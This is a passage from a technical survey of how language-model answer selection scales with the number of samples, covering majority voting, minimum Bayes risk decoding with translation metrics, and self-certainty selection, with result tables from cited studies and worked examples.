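The plateau at 45% reflects losses as well as gains. Problems solved more than half the time each contribute at least half their weight, so together they account for at least 10 of the original 27 points of accuracy. Voting therefore lost at most 17 points on the problems it ends up getting wrong. The gains on the other problems were 18 points larger than this loss, whatever its exact size.

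Bay and Yearick also reanalyzed the GSM8K samples of Brown and colleagues, with up to 10,000 responses per problem:

| Model | Single sample | Vote at the plateau | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On about one problem in eight, the smaller model's samples included a correct answer but the vote didn't select it. The vote couldn't be calculated for the MATH problems in these logs because the program for extracting numbers couldn't read answers written as formulas.

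Older results follow much the same pattern. Minerva with 62 billion parameters solved 21.8% of MATH problems with a single sample and 42.0% with a majority vote over 256 samples at the same temperature. Across the Minerva results, voting reached 97% of the accuracy it had with a large number of samples after 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K. Under Lewkowycz and colleagues' rule, 64 samples can reliably separate only answers whose frequencies differ by at least 25 percentage points. The early plateau suggests either that few problems had a smaller gap, or that votes on those problems settled on the right answer about as often as a wrong one.

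Bay and Yearick conclude that a few dozen samples are enough for selection. That number fits the benchmark averages, but it is too low for a particular question where two answers are almost equally common. They also predict that more varied answers would raise the plateau, but leave testing this to later work. The temperature results described above are consistent with their prediction.

### Questions on which voting does harm

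Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, looked at each question separately. The test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with 64 samples per question from two small models that don't use long reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy at n = 1 | Accuracy at n = 64 | Questions with lower accuracy at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
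| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting raised average accuracy over all 198 questions but lowered accuracy on most of them. Bahuguna had set aside 151 of the questions before fixing the hypotheses, and voting again lowered accuracy on most of these (60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama). Average accuracy on this subset rose for Llama and stayed at 31.8% for Qwen. This is good evidence that voting can lower accuracy on most questions even when the average stays flat or rises slightly.

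The count is less informative about how large the losses are, because it includes any question on which accuracy fell at all. A question that goes from 3% to zero counts as much as one that goes from 45% to zero. With four options and 64 samples, a model will get nearly every question right at least once, if only by guessing, so voting lowers accuracy on nearly every question it gets wrong. For Llama-3-8B, the vote was wrong on 68.7% of questions, and 65.7% of all questions lost accuracy.

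The average can rise because gains can be larger than losses. On a four-option question, voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points, by turning a narrow lead at 25% into certainty, but can lower it by no more than 50. The largest gains that Bahuguna measured were 66 and 70 points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46. The largest losses are also the least certain, because the correct answer to those questions had almost half the samples and narrowly lost. Another 64 samples might have made it the most common answer.

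Most of the harm could be avoided if one could tell which questions to vote on. Bahuguna calculated that using the correct answers to choose the best n for each question would give Qwen an accuracy of 48.6%. This estimate is too high because the same samples were used to choose n and to score the result, and the accuracy is more likely 44% to 46%.

Agreement among the samples didn't help to find these questions. Bahuguna tried a rule that drew eight samples, stopped if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted with 64. It used about a third fewer samples than always voting with 64, and its accuracy was the same. Even where agreement was highest, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are weak and the questions were hard, with Llama barely better than guessing, so these figures probably don't apply to stronger models.

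### Reasoning models

Voting curves for reasoning models also mostly rise and then flatten, but at higher accuracy. Komiyama and colleagues drew at least 80 answers per question from 11 open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, majority vote was more accurate with 100 samples than with 10 on all four sets.

With unlimited samples, the accuracy of majority vote equals the modal-hit rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 questions, this rate was an estimated 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a smaller model from NVIDIA. For GPT-OSS-20B, the most common answer was therefore correct on 27 questions. On the other three, adding more votes either drives accuracy toward zero or leaves it there.

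Komiyama and colleagues discarded responses without a readable answer, which helps the weaker models. They also drew both the curves and the limit from the same stored answers, so the vote converges on the most common stored answer. With 80 answers, the Minerva rule can separate two answers only if they are about 22 points apart, so on close questions the policy's most likely answer may differ from the most common stored one.

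Reasoning might make voting less useful, because a model that reasons at length may settle on the same wrong answer each time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model's weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

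Wrong answers became more alike with reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it, and the match rate rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the rise could have come from comparing different problems, since a model that reasons makes mistakes on fewer and harder ones. But when Althoubi used only problems that each mode got wrong at least twice, the rate still rose in all nine combinations that had enough of them.

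A correct answer that appears in fewer than half the samples is therefore less likely to win the vote when the model reasons. But this also happened on far fewer questions with reasoning, an average of 13.6% across the ten combinations, compared with 36.9% without it.

Althoubi compared eight models on MATH-500 and found that majority voting over eight samples, instead of using just one, raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had less room to improve because they already solved about 95% of the problems. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors.

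The 16-sample experiment of Ma and Zhang gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a reasoning model can lose by voting. In 9.3% of cases, the most common answer was wrong but a correct answer was present. If 16 samples are enough to identify the policy's most common answer, only these cases have much accuracy to lose, because accuracy is already close to zero on questions with no correct sample. In the 9.3%, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, since it isn't the most common. Moving to a very large vote therefore loses at most about 5 points in total, before counting gains on questions where the most common answer is correct.

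## How minimum Bayes risk selection depends on two sample counts

Majority vote helps little with free text, because a model that translates a paragraph a hundred times may write a hundred different translations, each with one vote. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection instead scores each translation by its similarity to the others. Another translation that differs by one word adds almost as much to the score as an identical one would, while one with little in common adds hardly anything.

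### The rule and an example

MBR uses samples in two roles. The *candidates* are the responses that the selector may return, and the *references* are the responses it compares them with. With R references, a candidate's score is its average utility:

score(y) = [u(y, r₁) + u(y, r₂) + … + u(y, r_R)] / R,

where y is the candidate, r₁ to r_R are the references and u is the utility metric. The selector returns the candidate with the highest score. The two sets are often identical, as *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) points out, so the selector compares every sample with all the others and with itself.

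Suppose a model gives three responses to a question about a timetable:

- A: The train leaves at nine.
- B: The train departs at nine.
- C: The bus leaves at ten.

Let the utility be the share of the five words that two responses have in common. A and B share four words, A and C share three, and B and C share two.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
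| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The selector returns A. B gives the same time, and A scores higher only because C also contains the word "leaves". When responses are compared by word overlap, even a wrong response can affect which wording is selected.

If the utility is instead 1 when two responses give the same time and 0 otherwise, A and B each score 2/3, and C scores 1/3. A candidate's score is then the share of samples with its answer, so majority vote is a special case of MBR. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) derives this for any number of samples, after discarding responses with no readable answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove that with exact match and unlimited samples, the best choice is the policy's most probable answer.

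### References and candidates

Most papers report a single n because the same samples fill both roles. Doubling n then changes two things at once.

More references make the scores less noisy. Suppose the utility of a candidate against one random sample has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average over 4 references is typically off by 0.05, over 32 by 0.018, and over 256 by 0.006. If two candidates differ by 0.02 in expected utility, 4 references are too few to reliably identify the better one, but 256 are usually enough.

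If the references stay the same, adding a candidate can raise the top score but never lower it, as in best-of-n with a reward model.

With a very large number of references, each candidate's score converges to its expected utility against a fresh sample from the policy. MBR is then best-of-n with this expected utility as the proxy score. Even with averaging, true quality will fall at large n if the responses with the very highest scores tend to be worse than those scoring just below them.

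With exact match, extra candidates soon stop helping. If the policy's most common answer has a probability of 30%, ten candidates include it about 97% of the time, as in the earlier coverage example. Once it is included, more samples help only as references, because no other answer has a higher expected score. The slow convergence of majority vote therefore comes almost entirely from the reference count. With long texts, extra candidates can keep helping, because a new sample can almost always be slightly more central than the best one so far.

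The amount of computation also depends on both counts. With C candidates and R references, the selector runs the utility metric C × R times, or a million times for 1,000 of each.

### How fast the noise shrinks

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a rate for the reference count. They imagine comparing responses with everything a human might have written, and define *regret* as the difference in expected utility between the best possible response and the one that MBR returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

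regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2W.

Here n is the number of references, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the policy's distribution and the human distribution. W measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The bound assumes that the utility lies between 0 and 1 and is the inner product of two embeddings, each a list of d numbers that represents one of the two texts.

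For large n, the part that depends on n shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. W doesn't shrink, because drawing more samples from a poor policy doesn't make the policy more like a human writer. In an extension of the theorem, errors in the utility metric add another term that doesn't depend on n.

The theorem is more useful for showing how regret changes with n than for estimating how large it is. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, and δ at 5%, the first two terms of the bound add up to more than 1 until n reaches about 2,850. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information up to that point. Ichihara and colleagues also note that COMET and MetricX, two widely used trained metrics of translation quality, don't meet the assumption about embeddings.

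The proof also leaves out the search over candidates. One step requires the selected response to score at least as high on the sampled references as the best possible response. This is certain only if the best possible response is among the candidates, which it almost never is unless the text is very short. The rate therefore describes how fast the noise in the averages shrinks, but not how fast extra candidates improve the pool.

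More references help only as far as their errors differ. Suppose human raters would score a candidate 0.6, and comparisons with two references give 0.4 and 0.9. Their average, 0.65, is closer to the human score than either comparison. If both references give 0.9, the average is off by 0.3, and adding more references with the same error won't change that. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, express this as an identity in which the squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the single comparisons minus their variance. The result is 0.065 − 0.0625 = 0.0025 in the first case and 0.09 − 0 = 0.09 in the second.

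Kamigaito and colleagues also argue from information theory that adding samples doesn't guarantee better selection unless the samples are independent given which candidate people prefer. This seems too pessimistic for a fixed set of candidates, because the chain rule for mutual information implies that an extra reference can't reduce what the references together reveal about the best candidate. But a simple average may still use that information badly.

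### More references with the same candidates

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) varied only the number of references. They drew 256 candidates per sentence from M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, on English-to-German test sentences from WMT22, the 2022 edition of a yearly translation competition. They then ran MBR with 4, 32 and 256 references and scored the results with six automatic metrics, including BLEU, which counts short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one, and COMET and BLEURT, which are networks trained to predict human ratings.

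| Utility metric | References | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (baseline without MBR) | – | 75.11 | 53.76 | 23.17 |
| COMET | 4 | 82.34 | 56.46 | 21.88 |
| COMET | 32 | 83.08 | 57.11 | 22.44 |
| COMET | 256 | 83.12 | 57.10 | 22.67 |
| BLEU | 4 | 72.74 | 52.10 | 21.47 |
| BLEU | 32 | 74.60 | 53.20 | 23.46 |
| BLEU | 256 | 74.93 | 53.64 | 24.07 |

Increasing the number of references from 4 to 32 raised every score in the table, but a further increase to 256 changed little. With only 4 references and BLEU as the utility, the chosen translations had a lower BLEU than the baseline. The top score among 256 candidates then depends largely on chance, since some candidate will happen to resemble those four references.

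Selecting with a given utility metric also raised that metric's score much more than the others. With COMET as the utility and 256 references, COMET rose by 8 points over the baseline, while BLEU fell by half a point. Soetedjo and colleagues call this overfitting to the utility metric and suggest that noise in the table of pairwise scores causes it. They rebuild the table from its strongest patterns before averaging and report gains on metrics other than the utility.

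However, noise from too few references can't be the main cause. If it were, using 64 times as many references should have narrowed COMET's lead over the baseline, but the lead grew from 7.2 points to 8.0. The cause looks more like a stable bias in the metric, which averaging over more references doesn't remove.

They also conclude that searching more candidates makes the overfitting worse, because it creates more chances to select one that scores well due to the metric's quirks. This is plausible, but the table doesn't test it, because the number of candidates was 256 throughout. The table does show that quality by these metrics didn't fall as the number of references grew.

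### More candidates

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) varied the two counts separately in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence, used BLEURT as the utility, and then randomly removed candidates, references or both. They compared the results with beam search, the usual translation method at the time, which builds a sentence while keeping only the few most probable partial versions.

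When the same samples served as both candidates and references, MBR needed only 8 to beat beam search on BLEURT from English to German, and 13 from German to English. With all 1,000 candidates but only 5 references, it still did much better than beam search, using 5,000 comparisons per sentence instead of a million. Removing candidates reduced quality more than removing references did, and Freitag and colleagues expected further gains with more than 1,000 candidates.

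The quality of the candidates also mattered more than the quality of the references. BLEURT was 76.2 when the larger translation model supplied the candidates and a smaller one supplied the references, and 73.0 when the roles were reversed. The larger model alone reached 79.0.

*Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) plots BLEURT against the number of samples, up to 1,024, for several sampling methods. A low temperature worked best with few samples and a higher one with many. In a larger pool, a few unusually good translations can make up for some bad ones.

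Both sets of curves measure quality with BLEURT, which was also the metric used for selection. The plotted score compares the chosen translation with a human one instead of with samples, so it isn't quite the score that the selector maximized, but it is subject to the same errors. If BLEURT overrates a certain kind of bad translation, the curve will keep rising as the selector finds more of them. The curves are therefore weak evidence that true quality is still rising at 1,000 samples. Judging best-of-n by its own reward model would have the same problem.

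### Human ratings

In the 2021 experiment, professional translators also rated the translations MBR selected from the full 1,000 samples. They marked errors by severity, so a lower score is better. MBR with BLEURT had a lower error score than beam search both from English to German (1.66 versus 2.03) and from German to English (0.27 versus 0.35). At this n, selecting with a trained utility metric improved human ratings as well as the metric's own score.

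MBR lowered human ratings for the smaller translation model, which had 93 million parameters instead of 375 million. Its average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6 where higher is better, fell from 4.31 to 3.55, even though BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5. The larger model's rating rose from 4.47 to 4.67. When the policy is weak, the references are poor substitutes for human translations and the candidates include many bad translations.

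This result compares MBR with beam search, so it doesn't by itself show that quality falls as n grows. At n = 1, MBR returns a random sample, and random samples from a translation model are often worse than beam search output. MBR with the small model may well have improved steadily from that low starting point without ever matching beam search. The same caution applies to every comparison below with beam search or greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

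The 2023 experiment by Freitag and colleagues comes closest to testing a wider search. Translators rated the translations that MBR selected from two pools of 1,024 samples, one drawn at temperature 1 and the other at temperature 2. Sampling for both pools excluded any token with a probability below 2%.

| Direction | BLEURT, temp. 1 | BLEURT, temp. 2 | Errors, temp. 1 | Errors, temp. 2 | Errors, beam search |
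|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| English to Chinese | 67.2 | 68.9 | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| German to English | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Chinese to English | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.02 | 3.38 | 3.61 |

At the higher temperature, BLEURT rose in three of the four directions, but translators found more errors in all four. Freitag and colleagues call this "reward over-fitting". Raising the temperature differs from raising n because it makes odd candidates more common instead of adding ordinary ones, and it also changes the references. Still, the experiment shows that a wider range of candidates can raise the utility score while lowering true quality. The paper leaves human ratings at smaller sample counts to future work, so it also lacks a curve of rated quality against n.

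Later work on a stronger policy found smaller benefits. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and had experts rate the results on 400 passages in each of six language pairs. The experts generally rated MBR with a single trained metric no better than greedy decoding. They rated it significantly worse in two cases, Chinese to English with MetricX and English to Malayalam with a version of COMET for Indian languages. Other trained metrics scored the same translations as clear improvements.

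Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older gains came mostly from more fluent text. Newer models already write fluently, so there is less to gain, while the losses in accuracy remain. In one example, a seller in the Chinese source replies that an order hasn't gone out yet. With MetricX as the utility, the selector chose a fluent translation that says the item is out of stock. The version of MetricX they used for MBR compares a candidate only with the references, not with the source, so a fluent mistake can score well if many samples contain a similar one.

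Combining several metrics worked better. The selector ranked the 128 candidates separately by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Experts rated one such combination significantly better than greedy decoding over all six language pairs. This is consistent with bias being the problem, since different metrics tend to overrate different mistakes. However, the study used only one rater per translation and tested only one sample count.

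Selection can overfit the utility metric even with few samples. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used 20 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter translation model. When they selected English-to-Chinese translations with COMET as the utility, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. They reached similar conclusions with 50 candidates. The change in COMET disagreed with the change in another word-overlap metric on about a third of sentences, and agreed with it on most of the rest.

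A fall in BLEU doesn't by itself show that translations got worse. In the 2021 experiment, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 on English-to-German translations that professional translators preferred to those from beam search, probably because BLEU penalizes less common wording even when it is correct. Pombal and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing COMET with human scores on translations from the 2024 competition, where selecting with COMET also raised the COMET score by more than the human scores justified.

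### Why agreement doesn't cancel a metric's errors

MBR with COMET can choose translations with wrong names and numbers, as mentioned earlier, even though comparing each candidate with the other samples is supposed to guard against such mistakes. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how often the numbers were wrong. They drew 100 translations per sentence, used them as both candidates and references, and checked the chosen translations.

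| Utility metric | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (overlap of characters and words) | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

In several cases the chosen translation had a wrong number or name even though most of the 100 samples had the right one. In one of these, the translation selected with COMET had a musician leaving a band in 1980 instead of 1970.

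Suppose 90 references contain the right year, 1970, and 10 contain 1980. With exact match on the year, a candidate with 1970 scores 0.9 and one with 1980 scores 0.1. A trained metric, however, might subtract only 0.01 when the years differ. The candidate with 1970 then loses 0.001 on average and the one with 1980 loses 0.009, so the candidate with the wrong year would win if its wording scored 0.01 higher.

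More references don't help, because a large majority of them already have the date 1970 and the metric gives the date very little weight. More candidates could make the selection worse by adding translations with slightly better wording but a wrong date. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial examples with wrong numbers and names, which reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

How well agreement protects against a bad response therefore depends on the utility metric. If the metric barely penalizes a certain kind of error, a response with that error scores almost full utility even against references that contradict it.

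### Whether a trained metric is a reward model

BLEURT and COMET both learn from human ratings, so the earlier objection that MBR with a trained metric still relies on a kind of reward model applies to them. Kovacs and colleagues describe the bias toward the utility metric as a form of reward hacking. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) applies MBR to general instructions with 30 candidates, using Prometheus, a language model trained to grade responses, as the utility metric.

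Selection can also overfit to a language model that grades responses. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus as the utility for Chinese-to-English translation, the average Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

The objection is right about where the score comes from, but comparing candidates with other samples can still make a difference. In the 2021 experiment, Freitag and colleagues also tried two versions of COMET that score a translation from the source text alone, without references. This is best-of-n with a reward model in all but name. For 1,000 samples from English to German, the human ratings were:

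| Method | Human rating (0 to 6, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| MBR with BLEURT | 4.67 |
| Beam search | 4.47 |
| Best-of-n, 2020 COMET without references | 4.05 |
| Best-of-n, 2021 COMET without references | 3.44 |

Some of the translations chosen without references were unrelated to the source sentence. MBR would tend to reject these because they don't resemble the other samples. BLEURT and COMET are different networks, and one may be more reliable, which confounds the comparison. The advantage also seems smaller with a better policy. In the ratings collected by Kovacs and colleagues, single trained metrics generally did not beat greedy decoding, whether or not they used references.

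Using simple overlap as the utility avoids the need for a learned scorer, but in translation it gives up most of the benefit. The 2021 raters gave MBR with BLEU an error score of 1.86 from English to German, between the scores for beam search and MBR with BLEURT. MBR with chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, scored 2.14, worse than beam search. Pombal and colleagues found that MBR with word-overlap metrics rarely improved any metric. Overlap metrics also have biases, and Amrhein and Sennrich cite evidence that MBR with BLEU inherits BLEU's length bias.

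Overlap works better when the output has a clear structure. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) uses MBR to mark which parts of a translation are wrong. Its utility metric measures how much two sets of marked characters overlap. With enough candidates, MBR identified errors significantly better than the baselines, including majority vote.

For some structured tasks, the selector can build an answer directly from the samples instead of choosing among candidates. If a question asks for a list, Tomov and colleagues include every item that appears in at least half of the samples, even if no single sample contains exactly that list. This minimizes the expected number of missing and extra items under the sampled distribution. With no candidates to search, extra samples serve only as references, making the estimate of how often each item appears more precise.

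## How self-certainty selection behaves as n grows

Self-certainty scores each response separately, so extra samples only add responses to choose from. Unlike extra references in MBR, they can't make the scores more accurate.

### The formula and an example

At each position in a response, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Kang and colleagues measure how far these probabilities are from uniform:

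self-certainty = −(1/(L × V)) × [sum of ln(V × p) over every vocabulary token at every position].

L is the response length in tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and p is the probability of one token at one position. At a single position, the formula gives the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the policy's token distribution. This is separate from the KL divergence that measures selection pressure.

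Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the policy gives them probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Multiplying by four gives 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose logarithms are 1.03, −0.92, −0.92 and −0.92. Their average is −0.43, so the self-certainty at this position is 0.43. Other distributions give:

| Probabilities of the four words | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 |
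| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 1.27 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 |

In the third row, the policy is split evenly between two words, yet the score is about three times as high as in the second row, where one word is a clear favorite. Every word counts equally in the average, so the score depends heavily on how small the probabilities of the unlikely words are. This matters even more with a real vocabulary, where almost all tokens are unlikely at any given position.

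The formula also leaves out which word the policy wrote, although that word affects the probabilities at later positions. Perplexity, an older measure of confidence, uses only the probabilities of the written words.

To explain why correct responses might score higher, Kang and colleagues prove that a small training step toward a word raises self-certainty at that position if the word's probability is already above the sum of the squared probabilities of all words. In the 70% example, that sum is 0.52, so training toward the most likely word raises the score, and training toward any other word at first lowers it. Training on good answers should therefore tend to raise self-certainty on similar text. But the proof doesn't depend on the word being correct, so training on a common mistake would have the same effect.

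### A maximum over responses

Self-certainty averages only over the tokens within each response. The selector then picks the response with the highest score, as best-of-n does with a reward model. If no two responses tie, both methods therefore apply the same selection pressure at any given n.

A single wrong response with unusually high self-certainty can be selected over correct ones. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty did worse than majority vote on mathematics problems with definite answers.

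### Accuracy up to 64 samples

Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and averaged their results over five repetitions. They excluded responses without a readable answer. Their baseline was the first remaining response, which is close to a single random sample. Besides MATH and GSM8K, they used CRUXEval-O, where the model predicts the output of short Python programs, and LiveBench-Math, whose problems were published after the model's release.

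| Benchmark | Baseline | Self-certainty, n = 8 | Self-certainty, n = 64 | Majority vote, n = 8 | Majority vote, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 54.63% | 56.70% | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 87.32% | 88.90% | 89.42% | 90.99% |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.9% | 45.38% | 45.83% | 47.58% | 50.42% |
| LiveBench-Math (n = 32 instead of 64) | 17.7% | 20.87% | 22.01% | 22.50% | 26.25% |

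Self-certainty selection improved with n on all four benchmarks, but the gains shrank quickly. On MATH, the first eightfold increase in samples added about 5.5 points and the second added 2.1. On CRUXEval-O, going from 8 to 64 samples added less than half a point, which could be noise.

Majority vote was more accurate at every n in the table, and on three of the four benchmarks its lead grew. On MATH, the lead went from 4.0 points at n = 8 to 6.7 at n = 64. On GSM8K it stayed at 2.1.

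According to the abstract, self-certainty scales with n in a way "akin to reward models". This is a fair description of the results on GSM8K, where self-certainty gained 1.6 points between 8 and 64 samples, compared with 1.3 for an outcome reward model, which scores the whole response, and 1.7 for a process reward model, which scores each step. However, the process reward model was much more accurate, reaching 95.15% at n = 64.

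On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty stayed above the baseline, whereas the outcome reward model was below it at n = 8, with 42.00%, and fell to 39.62% at n = 64. The process reward model rose from 47.53% to 48.61%.

The results were similar for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medium-difficulty MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 83.29% at n = 4 to 84.08% at n = 64 with self-certainty selection, and from 83.64% to 87.62% with majority vote. These figures come from a single run.

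Self-certainty is more useful when there is no final answer to vote on. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Llama's accuracy was 18.14% for a random sample, 21.21% with self-certainty at n = 8 and 21.90% at n = 64. Under the same three conditions, a larger model trained for programming scored 52.12%, 54.74% and 55.43%. Both models' accuracy was still rising slowly at n = 64.

### Declines in the same experiments

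Kang and colleagues also selected samples by other confidence measures, all computed from the policy's own probabilities. On LiveBench-Math, accuracy with these measures leveled off or declined after 16 samples, while accuracy with self-certainty kept improving. With perplexity, accuracy fell from 20.44% at n = 8 to 18.32% at n = 32, not much above the baseline of 17.66%. On MATH, accuracy with perplexity fell from 53.34% at n = 8 to 51.96% at n = 64, but it rose slightly on the other two benchmarks.

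These declines show that selecting without a reward model doesn't by itself prevent overoptimization. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity often favors responses that repeat themselves or stop without giving an answer. Perplexity might have done worse if responses without a readable answer hadn't been excluded, which removed the worst of these. The other measures also gave higher scores to longer responses, while self-certainty hardly depended on length.

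Universal self-consistency, in which the policy reads all the responses and picks the most consistent one, also got worse. Between 8 and 64 samples, its accuracy fell from 87.32% to 85.65% on GSM8K and from 43.78% to 41.25% on CRUXEval-O. This selector doesn't maximize a numerical score, so the cause is probably different. A small model may have trouble comparing 64 responses in one prompt.

Averaging self-certainty by answer produced the largest decline. This rule groups the responses by final answer, averages self-certainty within each group, and returns the answer with the highest average. On MATH, its accuracy dropped from 46.92% at n = 8 to 32.94% at n = 64, about 16 points below the baseline.

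The rule fails because the average for an answer that appears only once is a single score. Suppose half the responses to a question give the correct answer, and every wrong response gives a different answer. Suppose also that self-certainty scores are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 17 for correct responses, a mean of 16 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

With 8 samples, the average score of the four correct responses is typically near 17. The highest score among the four wrong responses is also near 17, so the rule picks the correct answer about half the time. With 64 samples, the correct responses still average near 17, but the highest score among the 32 wrong responses is typically near 18, so the rule picks the correct answer only about 1% of the time.

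A single overconfident wrong response is therefore enough to beat 32 correct ones, and more samples make such a response more likely. If we instead select the single response with the highest self-certainty, accuracy in this example rises from about 85% to 93%, because the correct group also gets more chances at a high score. The decline on MATH was smaller than in the example, probably because real models often repeat their wrong answers.

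Summing the scores for each answer instead of averaging them avoids this problem. The scores of different responses to a question usually differ by only a few percent, so the sum is nearly proportional to the number of votes. At n = 64, this rule reached 63.51% on MATH, almost the same as majority vote.

### Giving confident responses more votes

Kang and colleagues also combined self-certainty with voting, using a version of the Borda count, an election method based on rankings. They rank the n responses by self-certainty, and the response at rank r gives its answer this many votes:

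votes = (n − r + 1)^p.

The exponent p sets how much self-certainty counts. At p = 0, every response gets one vote, as in ordinary majority voting. As p grows without limit, the top-ranked response outweighs all the others combined, so self-certainty alone determines the selection.

In one of the paper's examples, six responses answer a question about the price of 16 glasses, and the correct answer is 64. From highest to lowest self-certainty, the responses give 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. Self-certainty alone picks 12.5, and majority vote picks 50. With p = 1, the responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 64 wins with nine votes, while 12.5 and 50 get six each. The answer 64 wins for any p between about 0.5 and 2.5.

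The results on MATH were:

| Rule | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (majority vote) | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| p = 0.3 | 59.04% | 63.60% |
| p = 0.7 | 59.04% | 63.85% |
| p = 1.2 | 58.86% | 64.10% |
| p = 2.0 | 57.94% | 60.02% |
| Self-certainty alone | 54.63% | 56.70% |

The 60.02% for p = 2.0 at n = 64 is probably a misprint. The paper's plot of accuracy against p for 32 and 64 samples includes p = 2.0, but its accuracy axis starts at 62.8%, too high to show that value. A drop that large would also be odd, because at p = 2.0 the top-ranked response of 64 still has less than 5% of all the votes. On the other three benchmarks, the rule with p = 2.0 stayed within 0.1 points of majority vote or beat it at the larger n. Accuracy must eventually fall to the 56.70% of self-certainty alone as p increases, but the decline may start well beyond 2.0.

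The best exponent p rose from 0.5 at n = 8 to 1.2 at n = 64. One likely reason is that with few samples, a high exponent gives a single response too much weight. At n = 8 and p = 2.0, the top response gets 31% of the votes. With more samples, confident responses can get more weight without any one of them deciding the result.

The gains over majority vote are small. On MATH, the best exponent at n = 64 added 0.7 points, or about 35 of the 5,000 test problems. On GSM8K, it added less than 0.1 points. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the exponent that did best on the test questions. Kang and colleagues recommend tuning the exponent on a few hundred separate questions.

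The choice of confidence measure matters less when confidence is only used to weight votes. On the hardest MATH problems, majority vote scored 37.99% in a single run. Borda voting with the better of two exponents reached 39.43% using self-certainty, 39.35% using a simple measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, and 38.60% using perplexity. Perplexity does badly as n grows when it is used to select a single answer, but it can still help as a vote weight.

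For any fixed p, Borda voting should level off at large n, much as majority vote does, so more samples won't help if the winning answer is wrong. At large n, a response's share of the votes depends only on its relative position in the ranking, so the law of large numbers applies. The answer with the highest product of frequency and average weight wins. For example, an answer that appears 30% of the time can beat one that appears 40% of the time if its average weight is more than a third higher.

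### Why 64 samples may not reveal a decline

The earlier analysis by Yano and colleagues suggests how accuracy might change beyond 64 samples when responses are selected by self-certainty alone. If scores are normally distributed and correct responses have the higher mean, accuracy eventually falls as n grows only if the scores of wrong responses vary more than those of correct ones.

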